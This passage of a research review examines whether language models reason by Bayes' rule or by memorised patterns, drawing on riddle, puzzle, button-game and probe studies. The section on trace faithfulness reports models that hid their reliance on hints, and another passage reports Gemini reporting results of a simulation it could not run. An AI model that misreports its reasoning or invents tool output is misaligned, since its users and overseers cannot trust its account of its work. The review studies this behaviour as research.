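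Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. One hundred people at Princeton University answered six questions each. The models were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, compared with 50.5% and 80.5% for people. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick when the plain answer was correct.

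Fascendini and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The first column of figures is the share of the 30 riddles that each model completed almost exactly:

| | Riddles memorised | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
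| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that had memorised more riddles solved more of the real ones, but this could be because more capable models are better at both memorising and solving. Comparing riddles gives stronger evidence. When a model reproduced a riddle more closely, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. Each standard deviation increase in how closely it reproduced the text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the real riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. General ability would not explain these opposite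 effects.

But a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles, yet one solved about a third of the altered versions and the other solved 86%, which is more than people did. Both scores are far from the average of 50.7%.

The comparison favours people in one respect. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so most of the remaining participants had no stored answer that could mislead them, whereas the models did. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart. Some of them would probably also answer "the horse is called Friday" before hearing the whole question.

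Riddles have no priors or likelihoods, and the main task is to decide whether to take the words literally. The 34-point drop therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail an altered mammogram problem. But errors on both kinds of problem may have the same cause, since the models that told the contestant to switch doors also seem to have followed a familiar story despite a detail that changed its answer.

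The type of change made to a Bayesian word problem probably matters a great deal. If only the percentages change, a model that remembers the method can put in the new numbers and get the right answer. Giving a number a new role, as the altered mammogram problem does with its 10%, is riskier because the model may put that number in the wrong place in the calculation.

### Famous puzzles made easy

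Two studies from 2025 altered famous logic and mathematics puzzles. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. They also gave 64 of the easy versions a new setting, which shows whether a model could do the easy problem when nothing reminded it of the hard one. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

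| | 97 original puzzles | 97 easy versions | 64 easy versions | Same 64 in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did worse on an easier version of the famous puzzle. They all did better when that easier version had a new setting, so the famous puzzle's wording apparently contributed to the errors.

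Malek and colleagues chose their items in a way that exaggerates both differences. They told puzzle writers to keep an easy version only if large models still got it wrong or still used the old solution. But when a model rewrote a puzzle in a new setting, they rejected the new version if that model couldn't solve it. The study shows that failures on easy versions were easy to find in 2025, but not how common they would be in an unselected set of easy questions.

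One probability item alters Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. In the original, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is correct, because a conjunction can't be more likely than one of its parts. The altered description adds that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement. The second option is certain, because the description states it as a fact. OpenAI's o1 chose the bank teller and explained the rule about conjunctions, which no longer applied because neither option was a conjunction.

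The other study, *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), used 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. It reports that leading models solved the originals almost perfectly. On the variants, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. In one variant, a prisoner must measure out four litres using several jugs, one of which already contains that amount. The right number of pours is zero, but a model answered one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write in the abstract that models do significantly worse than people on the variants, but the paper gives no human score.

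### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

A person who receives a famous puzzle with one word changed may reasonably assume that the sender made a mistake. On this view, a model that answers the original puzzle has worked out what the sender wanted to know, which can itself be a piece of Bayesian reasoning. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes understanding language in this way. The words are evidence about an intended message, and speakers sometimes drop or replace words, so

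P(message | words) ∝ P(words | message) × P(message)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener weighs how likely each message was in the first place against how likely it was to come out in these words.

Whether this excuses a model's answer depends on the size of the change. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 people who send something like a famous puzzle want the original, and 1 in 100 of those would make a particular one-word slip. If everyone who wants the altered puzzle writes it correctly, the odds in favour of a slip are 999 × 0.01 to 1, or about 10 to 1, so it would be reasonable to assume an error. But nobody adds a billionaire and a missing sheep to the Monty Hall problem by accident, and even if 1 in a million people did, the probability of a slip would be only about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar contrast.

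At least one model made such a correction. In a *Phantom Recall* item, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction". Ants that all walk clockwise never collide head-on, so the intended answer is zero. In the original puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. One model answered 3/4 and said that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This is a sensible reading of an odd sentence, so the answer doesn't seem to be a failure of reasoning.

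Other mistakes don't fit this explanation. Malek and colleagues altered a puzzle about four people crossing a river so that the boat could carry 300 kg instead of 100 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that the people and their supplies weighed 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once and answered five crossings. It had already applied the new limit, so it wasn't correcting a supposed error in the puzzle.

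Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested a prompt that told models not to assume a standard interpretation or use memorised solutions, and to read the problem twice and check their answer. Five small open models improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the best of them rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. If the models had mainly been correcting what they took for mistakes in the puzzles, telling them to stop should have helped more. However, small models also fail puzzles for many other reasons.

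Fascendini and colleagues consider the related reply that looking for a trick is rational because nearly all riddle-like questions have one. They answer that, whatever we call this behavior, the model has not checked whether this question needs a trick. That is fair for a model that never noticed the change to the question, but less fair for one that noticed it and judged it to be a slip. Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

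The two cases also differ in whether the user can correct the model's reading. Suppose a doctor writes that 10% of women who test positive do not have cancer. People often confuse this figure with the false-positive rate, so the doctor may have done the same. If the response includes the reading the model used, the doctor can correct it. If the response is only "7.5%", the doctor may never find out that the model answered a different question.

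### Reasoning modes and newer models

A reasoning mode usually reduced these errors in the studies that included one. In Avena and colleagues' experiment, configurations with a reasoning mode did clearly better on the counterintuitive problems, except for Mistral Large 3. In *Phantom Recall*, o3 beat GPT-4o by 30 points, but the difference was only 10 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 8 between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each pair consists of two different models, so the reasoning mode may not explain the whole difference.

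Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their nine models used a reasoning mode, so their averages may understate how well the models perform in normal use. But they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models at their default settings, so different defaults might account for some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on the rabbit-breeding puzzle that produces the Fibonacci numbers. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without a reasoning mode answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci answer.

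Models still have some trouble with reworded problems, too. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models did clearly better than other models on simple problems, but that their accuracy varied strongly between versions of a problem with the same structure and difficulty.

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since replaced the strongest models in these experiments. The riddle results are a poor guide to how the new models would do, because accuracy did not consistently improve between earlier versions. On altered riddles, it rose from 47% to 86% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 46% to 43% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

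## What do reasoning traces and internal activations show about the method used?

On problems that state all the numbers, models since GPT-4 have usually written out Bayes' rule and made most of their mistakes in the arithmetic. This written work is good evidence of a model's method if the model could not have reached the answer without it, and weaker evidence otherwise. Researchers have also looked for Bayesian updating in models' choices and internal activations, and have found partial signs of it in a few open models.

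### Mistakes in the written answers

Mu and colleagues collected 500 written answers to the six-draw cage problem from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model, to check the answers against a worked solution for nine errors in four groups: misreading the problem, leaving out the prior or the likelihood, miscalculating, and naming a cage that contradicted the working. The figures are percentages of answers, and one answer can contain several errors.

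| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the contents of the cages | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Misread the number of balls drawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread the result of the draws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored the prior | 82.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Ignored the likelihood | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior missing or wrong | 83.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood missing or wrong | 70.0 | 67.8 | 13.6 |
| Posterior missing or wrong | 98.4 | 72.0 | 21.8 |
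| Choice contradicted the working | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Choice differed from the Bayesian one | 35.2 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-3.5 usually left out the prior. Its likelihoods were also missing or wrong in 70% of answers, which helps explain why it did worse than someone who ignores the prior but reads the sample correctly. GPT-4 almost always considered both the prior and the sample but usually got a number wrong. GPT-4o calculated the posterior correctly in 78% of its answers.

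Most of these errors could not have been detected from the choices alone. GPT-4 got the posterior wrong in 72% of its answers but made a non-Bayesian choice in only 14%, because a wrong posterior leads to the wrong cage only if it falls on the wrong side of 50%. In one answer, the prior for cage A was 40% and five of the six balls carried an N. The likelihood for A is (2/3)⁵ × 1/3, or 32/729, but the model wrote 32/243, three times the correct value. Its figures imply a posterior of 85% instead of 65%, and cage A is the right choice either way.

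GPT-4o sometimes did the calculation correctly and then named the wrong cage. In one case it wrote that 1.5/16 (0.094) was greater than 112/729 (0.154). A human grader who marked 50 answers from each model found 7 such contradictions for GPT-4o and 1 for GPT-4. All 7 came from the 17 answers in which GPT-4o left its results as fractions. It apparently guessed which fraction was larger instead of converting both to decimals.

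The human marker and o3-mini agreed closely on which answers ignored the prior, but the human found calculation errors in 82% of GPT-4's 50 answers, while o3-mini found them in 64%. For GPT-4o, the human found errors in 22% and o3-mini in 20%, so the improvement in arithmetic from GPT-4 to GPT-4o may be larger than the table shows.

### Reasoning traces in the protein worlds

Filbry and colleagues examined reasoning traces for two small examples of their invented protein worlds, an analysis they describe as illustrative. In the simple world, Gemma 4 31B first listed the four proteins, their equal priors, the test result, and the average and spread of the measured attribute for each protein. It wrote down the formula for a normal distribution and calculated each likelihood, such as 0.354 for Xylocorein. It then multiplied the likelihoods by the priors and scaled the results to sum to 1.

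Models followed the same pattern in other simple worlds. They gave wrong answers because they made arithmetic mistakes or ran out of tokens before the last step. After reaching the right answer, they often rechecked it for thousands of tokens.

In the hard world, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised without prompting that the likelihoods had no exact formula, but it reported results from a simulation it could not run. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and approximated by hand, so not every reasoning model invents output in this situation. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's trace, so the original text may have differed.

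Another Gemini trace shows how an all-or-nothing likelihood can arise. Under a prompt that prohibited simulation, Gemini took one result as evidence for a protein with a positive "torsion index". Because Luminase and Somatoplexin almost certainly have a negative index, it called them highly unlikely and gave each a probability of exactly 0%.

Filbry and colleagues attribute this mistake to ignoring the chance that the index is positive, but by their own figures that chance is only about 0.15% for Somatoplexin and far smaller for Luminase. Ignoring the noise in the experiment was the more serious oversight. Under the stated formulas, Somatoplexin produces this result about 17% of the time and Luminase about 10%, even though their indices are nearly always negative. Somatoplexin was more likely than Glycorectin, to which Gemini gave 45%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have treated "unlikely"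 as "impossible" when they wrote that no nurses perform surgery, but their answers include no working to check.

### Is using the same formula every time rigid?

A model that writes out the same formula in every protein world is doing what a good statistician would do. The names and numbers are new each time, so it still has to take the inputs from the problem. The models also changed their method when the problem required it. Gemma 4 31B used the exact formula in the simple world and an approximation in the hard one, and Gemini wrote a working simulation once it could run code.

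Using the same rule repeatedly becomes rigid when a model applies it to a problem it doesn't fit. OpenAI's o1 made this mistake on the altered Linda problem when it cited the conjunction rule, although neither option was a conjunction. The trace was useful because it contained the misapplied rule, whereas the wrong answer alone could have had many causes.

A trace can also reveal that a correct answer came from a rule other than Bayes'. Guiomar and colleagues print two traces by the open model gpt-oss-20b for the same 15-round button game. The evidence at the end was:

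| Button | Red lights | Green lights | Share of red | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% | 44% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% | 14% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 71% | 29% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 50% | 14% |

At low reasoning effort, the model wrote only that it had seen C twice, both times red, and answered C. It had used the first two rounds and ignored the other five presses of C. At high effort, it listed every round, calculated each button's share of red lights and correctly answered A.

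Choosing the button with the highest share of red happened to give the same answer as Bayes' rule in this game, but the two methods can disagree. A button that lit up red on its only press has a higher share (100%) than a button with nine reds in ten presses (90%), but the second is about 22 times as likely to be the biased one.

The longer trace also contains a calculation that favored C. The model estimated how often an unbiased button would produce at least as many reds by chance as each button had, and got 31% for A and 28% for C (the correct figure for C is 23%). This makes C's record harder to explain by chance, but the model stayed with A. The two traces show that a longer trace can be more accurate without being more Bayesian, but they are too few to establish how often gpt-oss-20b reasons this way.

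### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

All these interpretations assume that the trace influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the trace. The trace must determine the answer and include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the trace must change the answer.

A correct trace followed by a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the reasoning in the trace. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that the model could have settled on the answer first and written the trace to fit it. Researchers therefore alter or remove the trace and see whether the answer changes. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the usual methods are to ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert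 a mistake, reword the reasoning, or replace it with filler.

For example, a researcher could change the base rate in a model's written reasoning on the mammogram problem from 1% to 10%. If the answer depends on that reasoning, it should rise from 7.5% to 47%. If the answer stays at 7.5%, the model may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have corrected the altered base rate.

Researchers can also add a suggested answer, or hint, to the prompt and check whether a model that follows it says so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on hints acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Models with a reasoning mode may still acknowledge hints more often than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were substantially more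 faithful than models without a reasoning mode, though the experiment covered only one type of hint.

Hints also affect models' answers to probability problems, since a user's wrong suggestion lowered every model's accuracy in Avena and colleagues' experiment. A trace on such a problem could look like an independent calculation even if the model was working towards the user's number.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by deleting one step of their reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when deleted. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on a set of medical questions. But when Grok 4 judged whether a text was positive or negative, its steps mattered less with its reasoning mode on than off.

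The study's term for unnecessary steps, "decorative", may be too harsh. If someone deletes the line 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 from the mammogram solution, a capable model can redo the multiplication and still answer 7.5%. A correct answer after the deletion therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the line when it was present.

How faithfully a trace shows the method probably depends most on the difficulty of the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs to reason to do well, and other work finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The models' long rechecking in the protein worlds may be an example of the second finding.

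Comparing a model's answers with reasoning switched on and off is the best available guide to the method it used on Bayesian problems. Gemma 4 31B found the exact posterior for Xylocorein only when it could reason in writing, and the likelihoods it wrote down lead to that number, so its trace is probably a fair record of at least part of the calculation. This argument doesn't work for the doctor and nurse problem, where a model can easily produce a plausible percentage without any working.

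### What a player's choices imply about its method

Guiomar and colleagues also studied the button game without relying on the text, by fitting a statistical model to each player's choices. The statistical model had separate parameters for different ways of departing from Bayes' rule. A player could be a person or a language model at a given reasoning effort.

The memory parameter, β, sets how much each round's evidence still counts later on. For evidence from round u, the weight at round t is:

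- exp(−β × (t − u)) if β is positive, so older evidence fades
- 1 if β is zero, so all evidence counts fully
- exp(β × (u − 1)) if β is negative, so the earliest evidence counts most

With β = 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago has 37% of its original weight. With β = −0.2, evidence from the sixth round has 37% of the weight of evidence from the first.

The strategy parameters describe how closely the player's choices follow the remembered evidence. For the final answer, if memory is perfect and the player has no favourite buttons, the chance of naming a button is proportional to its posterior probability raised to the power κ. At κ = 0, the player guesses at random. In the game above, the player would name button A 44% of the time at κ = 1, matching its posterior probability, and 75% of the time at κ = 3. At very high values of κ, the player always names the most probable button. A similar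 parameter lets the earlier presses follow the evidence more closely as it accumulates.

The remaining parameters cover preferences for particular buttons regardless of the evidence, a tendency to press the previous button again, and attention to which buttons are available. For every player, the fitted model predicted held-out choices better than the player's overall button frequencies did. In simulated games, it reproduced players' inference losses well (a correlation of 0.95) and their sampling losses less well (0.75).

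Successful players had β close to zero and a high κ. Differences in κ alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss among language models. More reasoning usually moved a model's β towards zero, raised its κ and made it less likely to repeat its last press. It only partly reduced preferences for particular buttons, and it changed the strategy parameter for the earlier presses less than it changed κ.

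Guiomar and colleagues say that reasoning moves models towards the human region of these parameters, but this may not mean that the models become more like people in particular. A perfect player also has β = 0 and a high κ, so anyone who improves at the game will move in roughly the same direction. The parameters describe a pattern of choices, which quite different internal processes could produce.

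By a more direct measure, models look slightly better at choosing evidence. After 15 rounds at low reasoning effort, the button GPT-5 named as its final choice had an average posterior of 52%, while the buttons it pressed to gather evidence stayed near 25%, no better than chance. At high effort, these figures were 80% and 61%. Across the eight models tested at both settings, more reasoning raised the posterior of the final choice by 21 points and that of the buttons pressed by 18. Reasoning made the models' presses depend on the evidence, though less closely than people's did.

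### Reading the choice from activations

Guiomar and colleagues recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, to see whether anything inside the model matched the fitted parameters. They used 50 games at each reasoning effort. Simple probes predicted the model's choice in each round with an R² above 0.8 at both settings, where 1 is perfect. A probe trained at one reasoning effort failed almost completely at the other, so the model seems to represent its choices differently in the two settings.

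In one game examined in detail, the evidence switched from favouring C to favouring A around round 11. At high effort, the activations resembled those typical of choosing C until round 11, then briefly those for B, and those for A from round 14 onward. At low effort, they stayed closest to those for C throughout. This difference was expected from the fitted parameters, which indicated that the low-effort player gave too much weight to early evidence.

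The evidence comes from only one game, and the researchers acknowledge that it is correlational. The probes also read activations from the last five tokens of the trace, when the model has often just written its choice, as in "So answer A". They may therefore have succeeded simply by detecting the written letter instead of a belief that led to the choice.

### Internal and stated beliefs in games of strategy

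Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, avoided that problem by reading activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, which date from 2024 and 2025, on three kinds of game:

- a two-player game repeated over many rounds, where each player picks A or B and a table gives the points
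- a poker game with three players, each holding one hidden card from a deck of 20
- The Chameleon, where all but one of the players know a secret word and try to identify the player who doesn't

In each game the model has to infer something hidden, such as the opponent's strategy. The researchers trained probes to predict the hidden fact from the model's activations, and called the result its internal belief. They also asked the model to state its belief. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

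The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on hundreds of games with known answers, while the model had no such training in stating its beliefs. If a model always stated probabilities that were much too low but otherwise tracked the truth, a probe would learn to correct this, and the internal belief would look far better than the stated one. Sobotka and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the probes were computing the answers themselves. Similar probes trained on the raw game history did nearly as well only at estimating how often the opponent chose each action.

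Updating was tested with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which correlates actual updates with Bayesian ones. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time. Each time an opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double, whether in round 2 or round 12.

In early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs did. The coefficient then fell for both, and for internal beliefs it dropped below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama 3.1 70B's internal updates in the repeated game were about the right size at first but later became too small (conservatism).

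Part of this decline may come from the measurement. Each update is the difference between two probe readings, so if longer histories make the readings noisier, the correlation will fall even if the model's beliefs are no worse. However, stated beliefs, which don't depend on probes, also became less coherent.

Other results suggest that the models handled long or complicated histories poorly. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and moves from the middle of the game least easily. The larger models' internal beliefs matched the opponent's true type more than 75% of the time when the two possible types differed in one overall strategy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type used different strategies in different kinds of round, compared with 50% for guessing.

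The models also made poor use of their internal beliefs. In the repeated game, playing the best response to those beliefs would have earned them more points in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over the model's actual play. When the researchers altered the activations to suggest a different opponent strategy, the model's play moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the internal beliefs to the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but did not reliably improve their results.

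By contrast, the version of Gemma 2 9B that learned from the Bayesian Assistant chose flights almost as well as an exact calculation from its own beliefs. The weak connection between beliefs and actions may therefore reflect a lack of suitable training. It may also reflect a lack of reasoning, since the models were instructed to reply with a single letter in the repeated game and the probes measured what they had inferred before writing anything.

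### Small networks that learn to update

Nobody knows the correct internal calculation for a large language model, so Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small networks on tasks whose exact posteriors are known. The networks were transformers, the type behind nearly all current language models. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text. The main networks had about 2.7 million weights, compared with billions in large language models.

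In theory, training a network to predict the next item in a sequence should push it towards Bayesian answers. If a hidden rule generates each sequence, the network minimizes its average error by weighting each possible rule's prediction by that rule's posterior probability. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a real network would learn to do this.

In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. After a network has seen 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and it should give each a probability of 25%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, so the network can't memorise them. A transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. For comparison, the uncertainty over four equally likely outputs is 2 bits.

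This result is weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning than it sounds, because a network can solve the task with a much narrower rule, spreading the probability evenly over the outputs that have not yet appeared. The LSTM, an older type of network, did almost as well.

A harder task requires real updating. An unseen system moves at random between five states and gives off a symbol at each step. The network receives the probabilities of each move and each symbol, which are new for every sequence. After a symbol, the correct belief in state s is

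new belief in s ∝ P(symbol | s) × sum over all states r of [P(move from r to s) × old belief in r]

The sum is the prior for the current step. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the symbol, then scaling so that the beliefs sum to 1, gives the posterior.

The transformer trained on 20 steps had an average error of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 steps the error was 0.029 bits, almost 400 times larger but still small compared with the 2.3 bits of complete uncertainty about five options. Renaming the hidden states made no difference. The LSTM and a simpler network without attention both had errors of about 0.4 bits. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results, but the growing error suggests that the network learned a very good approximation rather than the exact formula.

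Agarwal and colleagues also disabled parts of the networks. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. A version trained without attention in the top two layers still did well on 20 steps but had an error of 1.8 bits on 50. They infer from these results and from patterns in the activations that the first layer sets out the possible hypotheses, the middle layers rule some out, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise.

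They describe the result as a lower bound, because it shows that transformers can do this kind of inference but not that large language models do. A follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), looked for similar patterns in general language models. In Pythia-410M, one direction accounted for about 81% of the variation in part of the model's activity on purely mathematical text, compared with 12% to 25% on mixed text. The small networks had a similar direction, which tracked their uncertainty. Attention also narrowed from layer to layer, strongly in Pythia-410M and Phi-2 but much less in Llama 3.2 1B.

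These resemblances are only suggestive, because ordinary text has no known posterior to compare them with and attention could narrow for many other reasons. The small networks had also trained only on the task they were tested on. Gemma 4 31B, a transformer with more than 10,000 times as many weights, still gave Xylocorein 64% instead of 97% when it could not write out its working.

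## How should a test separate probabilistic reasoning from matched patterns?

A test can separate probabilistic reasoning from matched patterns by changing one part of a problem at a time and checking whether the answer changes as Bayes' rule requires. One correct answer to a familiar problem is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could calculate the answer or recall it. Avena and colleagues found that the newest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies reported on classic tests of judgment, so those tests are also becoming less useful.

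### Six versions of one problem

The mammogram problem is enough to show how this works. In the original, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive in 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without. Each of the other versions makes one change. The table gives the correct answer, which is also the Bayesian's, and the answers to expect from three other respondents:

| Version | Correct answer | Neglects the base rate | Repeats the textbook answer | Fills in the textbook formula |
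|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 7.5% | 89% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2. Same numbers, but about faulty parts in a factory | 7.5% | 89% | 7.5%, if it recognises the problem | 7.5% |
| 3. 20% of the women have cancer | 67% | 89% | 7.5% | 67% |
| 4. The woman tests negative | 0.2% | 18% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5. The test is positive in 10% of women with cancer | 1% | 50% | 7.5% | 1% |
| 6. 10% of women who test positive do not have cancer | 90% | 90% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

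The base-rate neglecter interprets the evidence correctly but starts from even odds. The last respondent remembers the method instead of the answer, and puts the three percentages into the formula in the order they appear without checking what each one describes.

In version 3, the two products are 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the posterior is 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 67%. In version 4, a negative result has a probability of 20% with cancer and 90% without, so the products are 0.002 and 0.891 and the posterior is 0.2%. The test in version 5 is positive equally often in people with and without cancer, so the probability stays at 1%. Version 6 states the answer.

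Only the neglecter fails the original. The neglecter and the repeater fail versions 3 and 5, but the formula-filler passes both. The repeater and the formula-filler fail version 6, but the neglecter passes because the answer doesn't depend on the base rate. Version 4 is the only one where all three give a different answer from the Bayesian.

Even version 4 is not enough on its own. A respondent who says "almost zero" after any negative result would pass it, and one who copies the base rate would pass version 5. The evidence comes from the pattern of answers across all six versions, so before running the test, researchers should write down the pattern that each rival explanation predicts, including common human errors. For example, people who neglect the base rate often report the test's sensitivity, which would give 80% in versions 1 and 3 and 10% in version 5.

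### Choosing the problems

A full test needs many more items, each with a Bayesian reference answer that follows from the prompt alone. Otherwise an answer scored as wrong may be right under a different reading of the problem. This happened in the tables of past cases that Sun and colleagues used, where the prompt left out how the features were related to the outcome. Having people answer every item first helps catch such problems. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of short tasks meant to be easy for people, four people answered each item, and a reviewer judged whether each wrong answer came from a solver's mistake or an ambiguous question.

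A model is very unlikely to have found the answer in its training text if the test uses newly generated worlds and invented terms, as Filbry and colleagues' protein tests do. Invented names can still carry associations, so it is worth swapping them between roles in half of the worlds. Avena and colleagues released their 20 counterintuitive problems with full solutions, which lets others check the work but makes the problems less useful as a test, because future models can train on them. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the program that generates the problems and drawing new ones for each test.

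The test also needs familiar problems, each in four versions, with the original and the altered structure each presented in both familiar and new wording. If a model fails only on the altered structure in familiar wording, the problem's resemblance to the original explains the failure better than its difficulty does. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, the two items in each pair also had about the same length and format, so neither length nor format could explain the difference in scores.

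### Varying the numbers

A few correct answers could come from luck or from a memorised threshold. Varying the prior and the likelihood ratio over a grid makes this much less likely, because the answers then form a curve that researchers can compare with the Bayesian one. A small grid looks like this:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio 1/4 | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 31% |
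| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 69% | 90% | 97% |

Someone who ignores the base rate would give the middle row's answers, whatever the prior. A conservative respondent who uses the square root of each likelihood ratio would answer 5%, 10% and 18% in the top row.

To summarise such a grid, researchers can take logarithms of the earlier formula with separate weights for the prior and the evidence:

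log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The economist David Grether used this approach in 1980, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) applies it to people who must weigh competing explanations of the same evidence. A Bayesian gives the prior a weight of a = 1 and the evidence a weight of b = 1. Suppose a is 1 and a respondent moves from 10% to 18% on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Their odds have roughly doubled when they should have quadrupled, so b is about log 2 ÷ log 4, or one half.

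Estimating separately how much weight people give to their earlier beliefs and to new evidence can reveal errors that partly cancel out. In the experiment reported in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), each useful clue should have multiplied people's odds by 1.5. People overreacted to the clues but also let their earlier beliefs drift back towards 50%, so an average of their final answers could have looked fairly accurate.

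The grid should keep likelihoods away from 0% and 100%, say between 5% and 95%. In the doctor and nurse problem, a nurse likelihood of zero could have been a tiny number rounded down, but rounding can't explain a zero if the true figure is 20%. A few separate items should include a true impossibility, to check that the model becomes certain when it should.

### Varying the questions

A test should change the order of the evidence between sessions, because a model may give too much weight to whatever comes last. Sun and colleagues shuffled each table of past cases five times. The test should also change the order of the questions. It should ask the questions together in one conversation and again in separate conversations, because models are often consistent only with numbers already in their context.

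A test should also ask for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations, because a model can choose an action to match a probability it has just written. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that separating the two is easier with models than with people, because stating a belief may affect a person's later choices. In its experiments, a model gave the probability that a patient was ill in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred.

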